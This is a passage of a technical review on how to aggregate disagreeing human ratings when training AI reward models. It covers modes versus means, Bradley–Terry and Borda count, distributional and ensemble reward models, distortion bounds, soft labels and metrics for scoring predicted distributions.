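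Such cases were uncommon. Wang and colleagues built a corpus of about 15,000 Chinese sentence pairs and collected 15 extra ratings for each of the 6,051 pairs on which the first four raters had disagreed most. A mixture fitted better than a single bell curve for 83% of the 2,000 contested pairs they tested. But only 11.3% of these pairs had a second component with at least a fifth of the weight, and just three pairs had a third. The researchers therefore kept a single bell curve for every pair.

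This is the best evidence here on how often disagreeing raters split into camps, and it suggests that wide scatter around one centre is much more common. When ratings scatter evenly around one centre, the mean and the mode are close together, so the choice between them hardly matters. But sentence similarity is not a moral or political question, and the rate of splits could be quite different for answers about religion or abortion. A small second camp is also easy to miss with only 19 ratings.

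### Grouping the raters instead of the ratings

Raters who side together on hundreds of answers probably share an outlook, whereas agreement on one answer may be a coincidence. To find such groups, Belay and colleagues calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, for each pair of raters on the items both labelled. They subtract kappa from 1 to get a distance, then apply k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a fixed number of clusters around their averages. They take a vote within each cluster, so each item ends up with several labels instead of one.

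They tested this on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Fifteen datasets had enough raters to cluster, and in the rest each rater counted as a cluster. The researchers trained models on the clusters' labels and combined the models' predictions by majority vote. For hate speech, the best version had an average macro-F1 score of 73.9, against 61.2 for a model trained on the overall majority label. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and weights every category equally.

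These averages are weaker evidence for clustering than they appear, because some of the majority-vote models seem to have failed in training. On Mozambican Portuguese sentiment, the majority-vote model scored 26.5, which is about what a model would score by calling every post neutral, since 66% of the labels are neutral. The 23.5 for Nigerian Pidgin is likewise almost exactly what a model would score by always answering "negative".

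The test labels were also majority votes, so a high score shows that clustering helped to predict the majority, but not whether the models kept the minority's view. The method sets the number of clusters to the smallest number of raters on any item, usually three, so it does not discover how many outlooks there are and would find three groups even among people who all thought alike.

*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) tried between 2 and 20 clusters and kept the number that separated the raters best, which for English was three. The clusters of 75, 224 and 49 people answered "yes" to 22%, 44% and 64% of texts respectively. These could be three outlooks on sexism or slices of a smooth range from lenient to strict, because k-means divides a continuous spread as readily as separate groups. A density estimate of the raters' "yes" rates would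 help to distinguish the two, since three real groups should produce three peaks and a smooth range would probably produce one.

### The case for a modal target

The main advantage of the mode is that people hold that judgement, or one close to it. The peak at 8.33 is within two points of all six scores in the upper camp, although no one gave that exact score. Quick Shift, a related algorithm, always returns a score that someone gave, because it moves each rating to the nearest rating with a higher density, if there is one within a set distance. Jiang (2017), in *On the Consistency of Quick Shift*, proved that with enough data the algorithm finds the true peaks about as accurately as any method can. With the Epanechnikov density at bandwidth 2, its peaks for the ten raters are 2 and 8. Returning a real opinion matters more when the opinions are texts, because the average of several embeddings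 may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

A mode is also more likely to be coherent when judgements have several parts. In the strategy exercise, mean shift applied to whole rulings would average only similar ones, so it could not combine the difficulty from one ruling with the modifier from a very different ruling, as separate medians can.

Distant ratings do not affect the mode. If the four low raters changed their scores to 0, the mean would fall from 5.8 to 5, while the upper peak would stay at 8.33. A Gaussian kernel gives distant ratings some weight, but very little at moderate bandwidths.

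Modal regression extends the idea from one answer to a whole training set. Ordinary regression predicts the mean rating for an answer with given features, and modal regression predicts the peak or peaks. Chen, Genovese and colleagues (2016), in *Nonparametric Modal Regression*, show simulated data that split into separate trends, where the mean runs between the trends and needs very wide error bands to cover them. Their method is a partial mean shift that holds the features x fixed and moves only the predicted rating y:

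y ← Σ yᵢ K(|x − xᵢ|/h) K((y − yᵢ)/h) / Σ K(|x − xᵢ|/h) K((y − yᵢ)/h)

Here xᵢ stands for the features of a rated answer and yᵢ for its rating. A rating counts if it is close to the current prediction and belongs to a similar answer. The most common judgement can therefore be estimated for answers with only two or three ratings by also using the ratings of similar answers, provided the features capture what raters disagree about.

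### The case against it

Estimating a mode takes far more data than estimating a mean. According to Genovese and colleagues, the best achievable error for a peak on a single scale shrinks with the fifth root of the number of ratings, while the error for a mean shrinks with the square root. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many raters for a mean and 32 times as many for a mode. Few feedback datasets have close to enough raters for this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset with at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts, which is large by the standards of the field. With three or five raters, the larger camp in the population can easily be a minority of the sample by chance, and then even a perfect algorithm will find the wrong peak.

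The tallest peak can also come from a smaller camp whose scores are closer together. Suppose four raters give 2, and six others give 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. With the Epanechnikov density at bandwidth 2, the peak at 2 is the tallest by a wide margin, although most raters scored the answer 5 or higher. A developer who wants the majority's view would do better to count the raters in each camp or use the median.

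A single mode also leaves out raters who cluster around a different judgement. It resists outliers because it is unaffected by judgements far from the main peak, whether they come from one eccentric rater or from a minority with a serious objection. Developers can report every peak along with its share of the raters, but this gives them a compressed distribution instead of a single target.

The mode, like the mean, depends on how far apart the points on the scale are. Suppose developers decide that each step above 7 matters twice as much as the other steps, so that 8, 9 and 10 become 9, 11 and 13. This spreads out the upper camp's scores, and at a bandwidth of 2 the tallest peak moves to the lower camp's score of 2, even though the median rater is still in the upper camp.

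With written opinions, the embedding model sets these distances, and a different model may group the same opinions differently. Peaks are also harder to estimate in high dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 16,000 times as much data. Carreira-Perpiñán warns that in high dimensions a tiny reduction in bandwidth can turn one cluster into many, so there may be no bandwidth that produces a few stable groups. Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and developers would need to compress them heavily before they could use mean shift to identify reliably who agrees with whom.

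## What does a model learn from comparisons made by people who disagree?

Most human feedback on chatbots comes as preference comparisons, often with a different person judging each pair. Developers usually train a reward model on the pooled comparisons rather than calculating a mean or a mode, and the loss function determines which summary they get.

The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model. If σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) stands for the model's curve from score gaps to probabilities, each comparison adds

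loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is close to zero if the chosen answer already scores much higher, and large if it scores much lower. When a share p of raters prefers A to B and there are no other answers to fit, the average loss is lowest at

r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p))

A 60–40 split therefore produces a gap of 0.41, and a 90–10 split a gap of 2.20.

In the earlier example, six of the ten raters preferred the divisive answer and four preferred the one they had all scored 6, so a Bradley–Terry model scores the divisive answer 0.41 higher. The gap would be the same if all ten raters found the two answers almost equally good and each had a 60% chance of picking the divisive one. The model assumes that everyone shares one set of scores and that disagreement is random variation, so it represents a firm split between two camps as a small difference in quality.

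### A ranking by Borda count

With three or more answers, often no single set of scores can fit every pair. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the best-fitting scores then rank the answers by Borda count, which is how often each answer beats the others on average.

The proof is short. At the lowest loss, a small change in any answer's score makes no difference, and setting the slope to zero gives, for every answer A,

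average over B of σ(r_A − r_B) = average over B of the share of raters who prefer A to B

Here B runs over all the answers, with A against itself counting as a tie. The right-hand side is A's Borda count, and the left-hand side increases with r_A, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), traces this identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

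Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers, which 60%, 30% and 10% of raters value as follows:

| Answer | 60% of raters | 30% | 10% | Mean | Average share of votes against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

Answer a has the highest mean, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But Bradley–Terry ranks b first, because b beats c by 90% to 10%, which lifts b's average win rate above a's. The fitted score for b is about 0.15 higher than the score for a, which implies that 46% of raters prefer a to b, when 60% actually do.

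The Borda count is also a mean, but of ranks. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile across the raters' rankings, so raters who value a at 10 count no more than if they had valued it at 4. An answer does well if few people rank it low, and critics complain that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

The result also depends on which other answers are in the comparison. If the developers added two near-copies of b, b would tie with each copy, and its average would fall to 57.5%, below a's 60%. This could easily happen, because chatbots often produce several paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proposed fix in their survey, which is to give less weight to answers that have close neighbours. The difficulty, as in applying mean shift to written opinions, is deciding how to measure closeness.

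Raters can exploit Borda count too. If just over a tenth of the raters, all supporters of a, falsely said they preferred c to b, a would come first.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training, as is standard, changes the voting rule. The model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example, answer a wins both of its contests and comes first. This preprocessing step can therefore change which answer a chatbot learns to give.

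These results assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so raising one score can shift others. The survey reports a proof that a trained reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can therefore rank an answer below one that every rater considers worse.

### When the ranking matches the mean

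Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry does rank answers by their mean utility if raters' departures from an answer's mean are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer. This means no answer can be more divisive than another. The ten raters don't meet this condition, because they split over one answer and agree on the other.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a different condition, which allows some answers to be more divisive than others. It assumes that, for any two answers, the raters' differences in utility are spread symmetrically around their average. The majority then always prefers the answer with the higher mean utility. Bradley–Terry can still misrank the answers because it is also fitted to the size of each majority. The paper therefore replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with zero-one loss, which counts only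 how often raters chose the answer that the model scores lower.

They tested this on simulated people modelled on real users, without assuming symmetry. The standard method got the population's average preference wrong on 12% of comparisons, compared with 8% for their method. But their method needs more data. The guaranteed bound on its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes eight times as many.

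Without such a condition, no method can reliably rank answers by their mean value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which everyone values answer a at 0. In the first, half the people value answer b at 3 and half at −1, so b's mean value is +1. In the second, half value b at 1 and half at −3, so b's mean value is −1. In both populations, half the people vote for a and half for b. An algorithm given only the votes must therefore produce the same ranking for both, and that ranking will be wrong for one of them no matter how many people vote.

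### The college-aid example

The same paper describes a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the users come from richer families and lose 1 unit of utility by having to skip past it. The other 20% gain 10 units, because they learn how they could afford college. The mean effect of showing the information is

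0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

On average, it is better to show it, but 80% of the votes favour leaving it out. The Bradley–Terry score for showing it is therefore 1.39 lower than the score for leaving it out, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. The scores would be the same if the poorer students gained 1,000 units instead of 10.

Honest ratings on a common scale would have solved the problem, because a reward model trained on them with squared error would have learned the mean of +1.2. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that letting the people with the most extreme preferences decide could be dangerous. Comparisons at least prevent anyone from winning by claiming to care a thousand times more than everyone else.

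The sign estimator does not help here. Many people lose a little and a few gain a lot, so the majority prefers the option with the lower mean utility.

The problem can remain even when people sometimes choose the option they like less. Aouad and colleagues consider an option from which 70% of users gain 1 unit and 30% lose a large amount. Someone who gains 1 unit chooses it 73% of the time, so the option receives at least 0.7 × 73% = 51% of the votes, however much the others lose.

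They also show how the pooled fit combines raters' weights when the score is a weighted sum of features. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution, training averages the raters' weights after multiplying each rater's weights by that rater's average p(1 − p) across pairs. Here p is the rater's chance of picking one of the two answers, so p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the rater is torn and about 0.01 when the rater is 99% sure. The multiplier is therefore smaller for raters who are usually sure, which is the reverse of the bias in the averaged Moral Machine model, where consistent voters had more influence.

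In Aouad and colleagues' formula, the multiplier falls roughly in inverse proportion to the strength of a rater's preferences, so the rater's influence levels off as those preferences get stronger and does not drop to zero. Someone who cares a hundred times as much as a moderately decided rater has about the same influence. The formula therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that, in the limit, the pooled fit ignores the most decided raters altogether.

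### Reward models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which they call distributional preference learning. In the mean-and-variance version, the model gives answer A a normal distribution with mean μ_A and standard deviation s_A. If a rater chose A over B, the loss is

−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

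where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The categorical version picks a set of evenly spaced scores, ten in their experiments, and predicts the probability of each. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B, with ties counting as half. This version can represent two camps, since it can put 40% of the probability on low scores and 60% on high ones.

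Comparisons give some evidence of how widely raters' scores for an answer vary. A divisive answer sometimes loses to poor answers and sometimes beats good ones, so its win rates stay closer to 50% than those of an uncontroversial answer with the same mean score. A larger variance fits that pattern. However, the formula treats the two scores as independent draws, even though the same rater judged both answers.

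The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Harmful requests appeared mostly in the harmlessness half, so a model could infer the criterion from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. The disagreement in this experiment is thus between two sets of instructions rather than between groups of people, and an AI model supplied half of the labels.

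For the mean-and-variance model, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but 53% on the two combined. The rest came from spread within each response's predicted distribution. The categorical model showed the same pattern, with 63%, 53% and 41%. Both models detected the conflict between the two criteria, although the data didn't label which criterion applied to each comparison.

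The second test used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The researchers counted how often a reward model preferred the harmful response, first by its mean score and then by the score at the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution:

| Reward model, trained on both criteria | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
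|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the low end of the predicted distribution, which penalises a response that is excellent by one criterion and terrible by the other. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. These 2023 results come from a small model, Llama 2 7B, and concern the reward model's preferences. The researchers did not train a chatbot with that reward model.

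Scoring options by a low quantile works like a veto, and who benefits depends on which option is assigned a value of 0. In the college-aid example, leaving the information out is worth 0 to everyone and showing it is worth −1 to most users, so a model that uses a low quantile leaves it out. If showing it is set to 0 instead, the same preferences make leaving it out worth +1 to most users and −10 to the rest, and the model shows it. Comparisons record only differences between options, so they cannot determine which description is right.

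### Fixing the scale with anchors

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a related problem with the mean-and-variance model. Adding the same number to every mean leaves the predicted votes unchanged, as does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. For example, a difference of 1 between two means with standard deviations of 1 predicts the same vote as a difference of 2 with standard deviations of 2. Developers therefore cannot interpret a variance of 4 by itself or compare it with the variance from another model.

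Their solution adds judgements of single answers against two fixed standards, or anchors. Each answer gets a label for whether it clears a low bar τ₁ and another for whether it clears a high bar τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances of clearing each bar, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Two equations then determine the two unknowns:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + s × z₁

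Suppose the bars are at 4 and 7, and an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 50% chance of clearing the second. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 3.

The method fails for the ten raters. The same six raters put the answer above both bars, at 4 and 6, so z₁ equals z₂ and the formula divides by zero. A normal curve cannot fit these ratings because they leave a gap in the middle. Anchors can set the scale of a distribution with one peak, but they cannot show that a distribution has two.

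Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with split votes. Their unanchored mean-and-variance model did about as well as Bradley–Terry, and its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, which suggests that predicting the standard deviation added little. Anchors weakened the correlation. They also trained models built on Llama 3.2 3B on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The Bradley–Terry model agreed with the benchmark's labels 71.7% of the time, the unanchored model 73.2%, and the three anchored versions between 78.4% and 82.1%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, at least two of the three anchored versions scored below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

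It is unclear how much of the gain comes from fixing the scale. The shift and rescaling that Fang and colleagues identify don't change how a model ranks answers, whether by mean or by a low quantile. The anchored models also had extra training labels, from another reward model or from AI judges, that the baselines lacked. Good labels from a stronger model could raise accuracy by themselves. These labels also don't directly measure how far human raters disagree, since each came from a single automated score.

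### An ensemble that splits like the raters

Another approach is to train several reward models that can rank the same responses differently. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) give each model a weight so that the weights match the raters' preferences. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the models that score A higher should hold 60% of the weight. They call such an ensemble pairwise calibrated, and measure its error as the squared difference between the share of weight and the share of raters, averaged over pairs.

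An ensemble with one model per rater would be perfectly calibrated but impractical. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with every vote share known, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. But an approximate ensemble can be small, because the number of models needed for an average error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of raters.

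The training method adds one model at a time. The first learns to predict the vote shares. The second learns from the errors that remain, and the method then readjusts the weights of both. It keeps adding models this way until more of them no longer help. The method doesn't require sorting raters into groups or even recording who cast which vote.

In ensembles trained on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four models were enough to achieve a lower error on new prompts than any single ranking could, and the gains tapered off at about six models. A single ranking assigns all the probability to one side, so its error on a 60–40 split is at least 0.4² = 0.16.

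The baseline in this comparison is easy to beat because it counts only which answer a model ranks higher. A single Bradley–Terry model can express a 60–40 split with a score gap of 0.41. The better argument for an ensemble is that each member has its own consistent ranking, so developers can train a separate chatbot on each. In the college-aid example, models with 20% of the weight would favour showing the information, so at least one chatbot would learn to show it.

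Even an ensemble that matches the votes on every pair perfectly can still be wrong about how the raters rank the answers, because different populations can produce identical votes. Suppose half the raters rank three answers a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair ties, as it would if half ranked them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b. Yet b is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the raters in the second.

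Slightly richer questions can supply the missing information. The survey by Halpern and colleagues cites proofs that two comparisons from each rater, or a choice of the best of three answers, can be enough to recover the different types of rater, given some assumptions about how raters' preferences are structured. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### How much average utility can comparisons lose?

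Comparisons do contain some information about strength of feeling, because people waver more over choices that matter less to them. To see how much, we can rescale the college-aid example so that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1. A richer student then gets a utility of 0.1 from leaving the information out and 0 from showing it, while a poorer student gets 0 from leaving it out and 1 from showing it. We can model each user as picking the option they prefer with probability σ(β × gap in utility), where β measures how decisive people are.

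| β | Richer students who vote to leave it out | Poorer students who vote to show it | Total vote for showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 88% | 54% |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 100% | 42% |
| No wavering | 100% | 100% | 20% |

When people waver a lot, the richer students' votes nearly cancel out and the better option wins. As people become more decisive, the better option starts to lose, and by a growing margin. More careful raters would therefore make the result worse in this example.

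Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study the size of the resulting loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. In this example, showing the information gives an average utility of 0.2 and leaving it out gives 0.08, so the ratio for a method that leaves it out is 2.5.

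They prove that when each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.3 at β = 2, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. The proof uses a population much like the one above, in which a small minority values one answer at 1 and a large majority slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every pair of answers ties, so no amount of voting reveals the valuable answer.

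Earlier results had shown that some loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues measure its size, which they call distortion, and use it to compare training methods. For Bradley–Terry without other constraints, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of the formula above, and at least about β when β is large. Their analysis treats direct preference optimisation as equivalent, so the same bounds apply to it.

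In practice, developers also limit how far training can move a chatbot from its original behaviour, which can make the loss much greater. Suppose most comparisons involve an answer c that the chatbot almost never gives. The scores of two other answers, a and b, then mostly reflect how each does against c. A tiny group that loves b can give it a slightly better record against c, even if raters value a far more on average. The limit keeps the chatbot from switching to c, so training moves it towards b instead of a. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion here can grow exponentially with β.

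Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by not using scores. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat, on average, in head-to-head votes. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the formula above, with or without the limit on movement, so no method has a better guarantee. In the earlier three-answer example, it would choose a, as the mean does. It would still leave out the college-aid information if nobody wavered, because it uses only the votes.

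Typical losses may be far smaller than the worst case. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees, then used held-out ratings to measure the loss, or distortion. Nash learning had a distortion of only 1.28 even for the worst-served group.

Their own method lowered this to 1.08 by giving different groups different mixes of answers. It extends the optimal guarantee to every group the developers name in advance, including overlapping ones, and measures each group against its best single mix. The developers need to know which groups a user belongs to, both in training and in use. If the college chatbot knew which students came from low-income families, it could show the information only to them. The average gain in the original example would then be 0.2 × 10 = 2 units,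 compared with 1.2 from showing it to everyone.

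## How can the full distribution of judgements serve as a target?

When raters judge answers one at a time, developers can train a model to predict the share of raters who will choose each option. These shares are the soft label. If six of ten raters find an answer acceptable, the model should learn to predict 60% approval.

### The loss that leads to the raters' shares

The usual loss for soft labels is cross-entropy. If a share p_c of the raters chose option c, and the model gives that option the probability q_c, the loss is

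H(p, q) = −Σ p_c log q_c

For the answer with 60% approval, the loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), where q is the approval that the model predicts. Its slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.6, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.67. The loss is 0.69 for a prediction of 50%, 0.98 for 90% and 1.85 for 99%.

The same holds for any number of options. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, split the loss into two parts:

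H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The cross-entropy between the raters' shares and the model's prediction is the sum of two parts. The first, entropy, measures how divided the raters are, and training can't change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the prediction equals the raters' shares and positive otherwise. With a hard label, the loss is −log q, where q is the model's predicted probability for the winning option, and it keeps falling as q approaches 100%. The model therefore learns to be as certain about a 6–4 vote as about a 10–0 vote.

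Singh and colleagues are also wrong to claim that swapping p and q in the divergence would make the model put all its probability on the most common label, at least if the model can predict any set of shares. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, the swapped divergence is 0.51 when the model predicts the first label with certainty, and zero when it predicts the actual shares. The direction matters when the model can't match the raters' distribution. For example, if it has to fit one bell curve to two distant groups of ratings, the usual direction favours a wide curve that covers both groups, while the swapped one favours a narrow curve over one of them.

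Developers can train towards the distribution without calculating the shares. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, show that training on one randomly chosen rater's label at each pass gives the same loss, on average, as training on the shares. For the 60–40 answer, the label is "acceptable" in 60% of passes, and the upward and downward updates cancel out once the model predicts 60%. Treating every rater's label as a separate training example also works, except that items with more raters then count for more. Developers who train on individual labels are therefore already training towards the distribution.

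Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared these options on photographs, each of which about 50 people had sorted into one of ten categories. Training on either soft labels or randomly drawn labels gave a cross-entropy of 0.51 on new photographs, compared with 0.73 for majority labels (lower is better). With only five votes per photograph, random labels did slightly better than soft labels (0.56 versus 0.59).

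For a yes-or-no question, the distribution is the same target as the mean. If "acceptable" counts as 1 and "unacceptable" as 0, the mean of the ten verdicts is 0.6, and minimising either squared error or cross-entropy leads to that value. The distribution contains more information than the mean only when there are at least three options.

It's also unclear from a prediction of 60% alone whether the raters disagree or the model lacks information. Suppose a model can't tell ten answers apart. If 60% of the raters accept each answer, the model's best prediction for each is 60%. But 60% is also the best prediction if all the raters accept six of the answers and reject the other four.

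### Predicting the shares or predicting each rater

The alternative is to predict how each rater would judge an item and then add up the predictions. One baseline in *Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) is a simple version of this, with a separate classifier for each rater. It then takes a majority vote of the classifiers, which discards the distribution.

More recent systems use one language model for all the raters. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, give the model a few demographic details about a rater, a new item, and as many of that person's past ratings as fit in the prompt (about 16 to 35 on average, depending on the dataset). The model then assigns a probability to each rating the person might choose, and the average of these probabilities over the raters is the soft label. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a similar system that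 predicts only each rater's most likely label and then combines those labels.

These two ways of combining predictions can give very different results. If each of ten raters has a 60% chance of accepting an answer, averaging the probabilities gives 60% approval, but counting each rater's most likely label gives 100%. Counting is accurate only when individual raters are predictable.

Predicting each rater's judgements shows who disagrees with whom, which predicting only the shares cannot do. Suppose five of the ten raters accept answer A and five accept answer B. The soft label is 50% for both answers, whether or not the same five people accept both. If they do, the other five accept neither. If the two groups don't overlap, everyone accepts one of the answers, and a chatbot that knew which group a user belonged to could satisfy all ten.

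Per-rater predictions also let developers correct an unbalanced panel. If eight of ten raters come from a group that makes up half of the users, developers can give those eight less weight when they add up the predictions. Developers can also estimate how a rater would have judged an item they never saw.

Raters' habits also show up in individual records. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), annotators labelled how two pieces of text relate to each other, and each had favourite labels. For instance, a year mentioned in one text led two of three annotators to choose a label for events that happen at different times. In the 100 items the researchers examined closely, 31% of the annotations differed because the text was ambiguous and 11% because of errors. Someone who had only the share of annotators choosing each label could not tell an annotator's general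 habit from an ambiguity in a particular text.

The method needs a record of who gave which rating, and enough ratings from each person to learn from. Both systems that use past ratings competed in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements task, a competition to predict how raters will disagree. Its organisers, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), report in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* that the three best systems all built their soft labels from per-rater predictions. However, every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions about new raters.

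### How to score a predicted distribution

Earlier editions of the competition scored predictions by cross-entropy. The organisers dropped it because Rizzi and colleagues had found in 2024 that it behaves counterintuitively as a metric. One problem is that a perfect prediction can have a higher loss than a poor one. A perfect prediction of a 60–40 split has a loss of 0.67, while a prediction of 60% approval when every rater approves has a loss of 0.51, although it is 40 points off. Subtracting the raters' entropy would fix this, but the loss would still have no upper limit, so one confident mistake could dominate the average over a whole test.

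Leonardelli and colleagues replaced it with two distances, both of which are zero for a perfect prediction. The Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares for each option. The organisers used it for labels without an order, such as "ironic" and "not ironic". They used the Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains this distance as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

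| Raters' scores | Prediction | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 | All 4 | 2 | 1 |
| All 5 | All 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 10 | All 6 | 2 | 3 |
| The same ten | All 8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| The same ten | 40% give 2, 60% give 8 | 1 | 0.6 |

If all the raters say 5, the Manhattan distance is the same for a prediction of 4 as for a prediction of 1, even though 4 is much closer. The Wasserstein distance is four times as large for the prediction of 1. It also measures how much better a rough description of the two camps is than any single score for the ten raters from the earlier sections. When a prediction puts everyone at one score, the Wasserstein distance is the average absolute error, so the best single score is the median.

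Both distances can favour a less accurate model when items have few raters. Suppose 60% of people would approve each of a large number of answers, but only one person rates each answer. A model that accurately predicts 60% approval has an average Manhattan distance of 0.96. A model that always predicts 100% has an average of 0.8, so it looks better. Cross-entropy would favour the accurate model, so it is the safer loss for training, whatever its faults as a metric. This may be one reason Sorensen and Choi got better development scores on two of the four datasets by mixing their averaged probabilities with the single answer they had predicted for each rater.

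For labels without an order, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) propose an easier score to interpret, soft accuracy, in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*. It takes the smaller of the predicted and actual shares for each option and adds these up. If the raters split 60–40 and the model predicts 90–10, the soft accuracy is 60% + 10% = 70%. Soft accuracy equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance between the two distributions. A popular alternative, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, gives the same prediction 0.91 out of 1. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that this alternative is never lower than soft accuracy and warn that it can give a wrong prediction a nearly perfect score.

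Some researchers check only whether a model is uncertain about the items that divide the raters. This is useful for flagging contested cases, but it doesn't test whether the model predicts which verdict most raters gave. On a yes-or-no question with approval share p, the variance of the verdicts is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at both 20% and 80% approval. A model could therefore match the variance on every item while predicting that most raters approve of the answers that most of them reject.

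In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) use this example to explain why they report both the correlation between predicted and actual variance and the average gap between predicted and actual shares. The average gap can also mislead. Suppose the true shares for two items are 33% and 40%. Predictions of 40% and 33% are closer on average than predictions of 15% and 40%, but only the second pair gives the more contested item the higher share.

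Ordinary accuracy measures only whether the model's top label matches the majority's, so predictions of 51% and 99% approval count as equally correct for the answer with 60% approval. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) concludes that these metrics measure different things and that none should take priority everywhere. A team that wants to flag contested answers for human review needs a different score from one that wants to estimate how many users will object.

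### What a forced choice hides

All of these scores treat the raters' recorded labels as the truth. But if a rater thinks two labels are reasonable and the form allows only one, the recorded label wrongly suggests a firm choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between people because it can occur with a single rater. For example, a rater may see that a comment is toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another.

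Their remedy is to let raters mark every option that could reasonably apply. Suppose 45% of raters would mark only "toxic", 25% only "not toxic" and 30% both. If those who see both readings choose at random when they have to pick one, the same opinions give four different summaries:

| Instruction to raters | What developers keep | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one | The top label | Toxic |
| Pick one | The share for each label | 60% toxic, 40% not toxic |
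| Mark all that apply | Labels that at least half accept | Both |
| Mark all that apply | The share who accept each label | 75% toxic, 55% not toxic |

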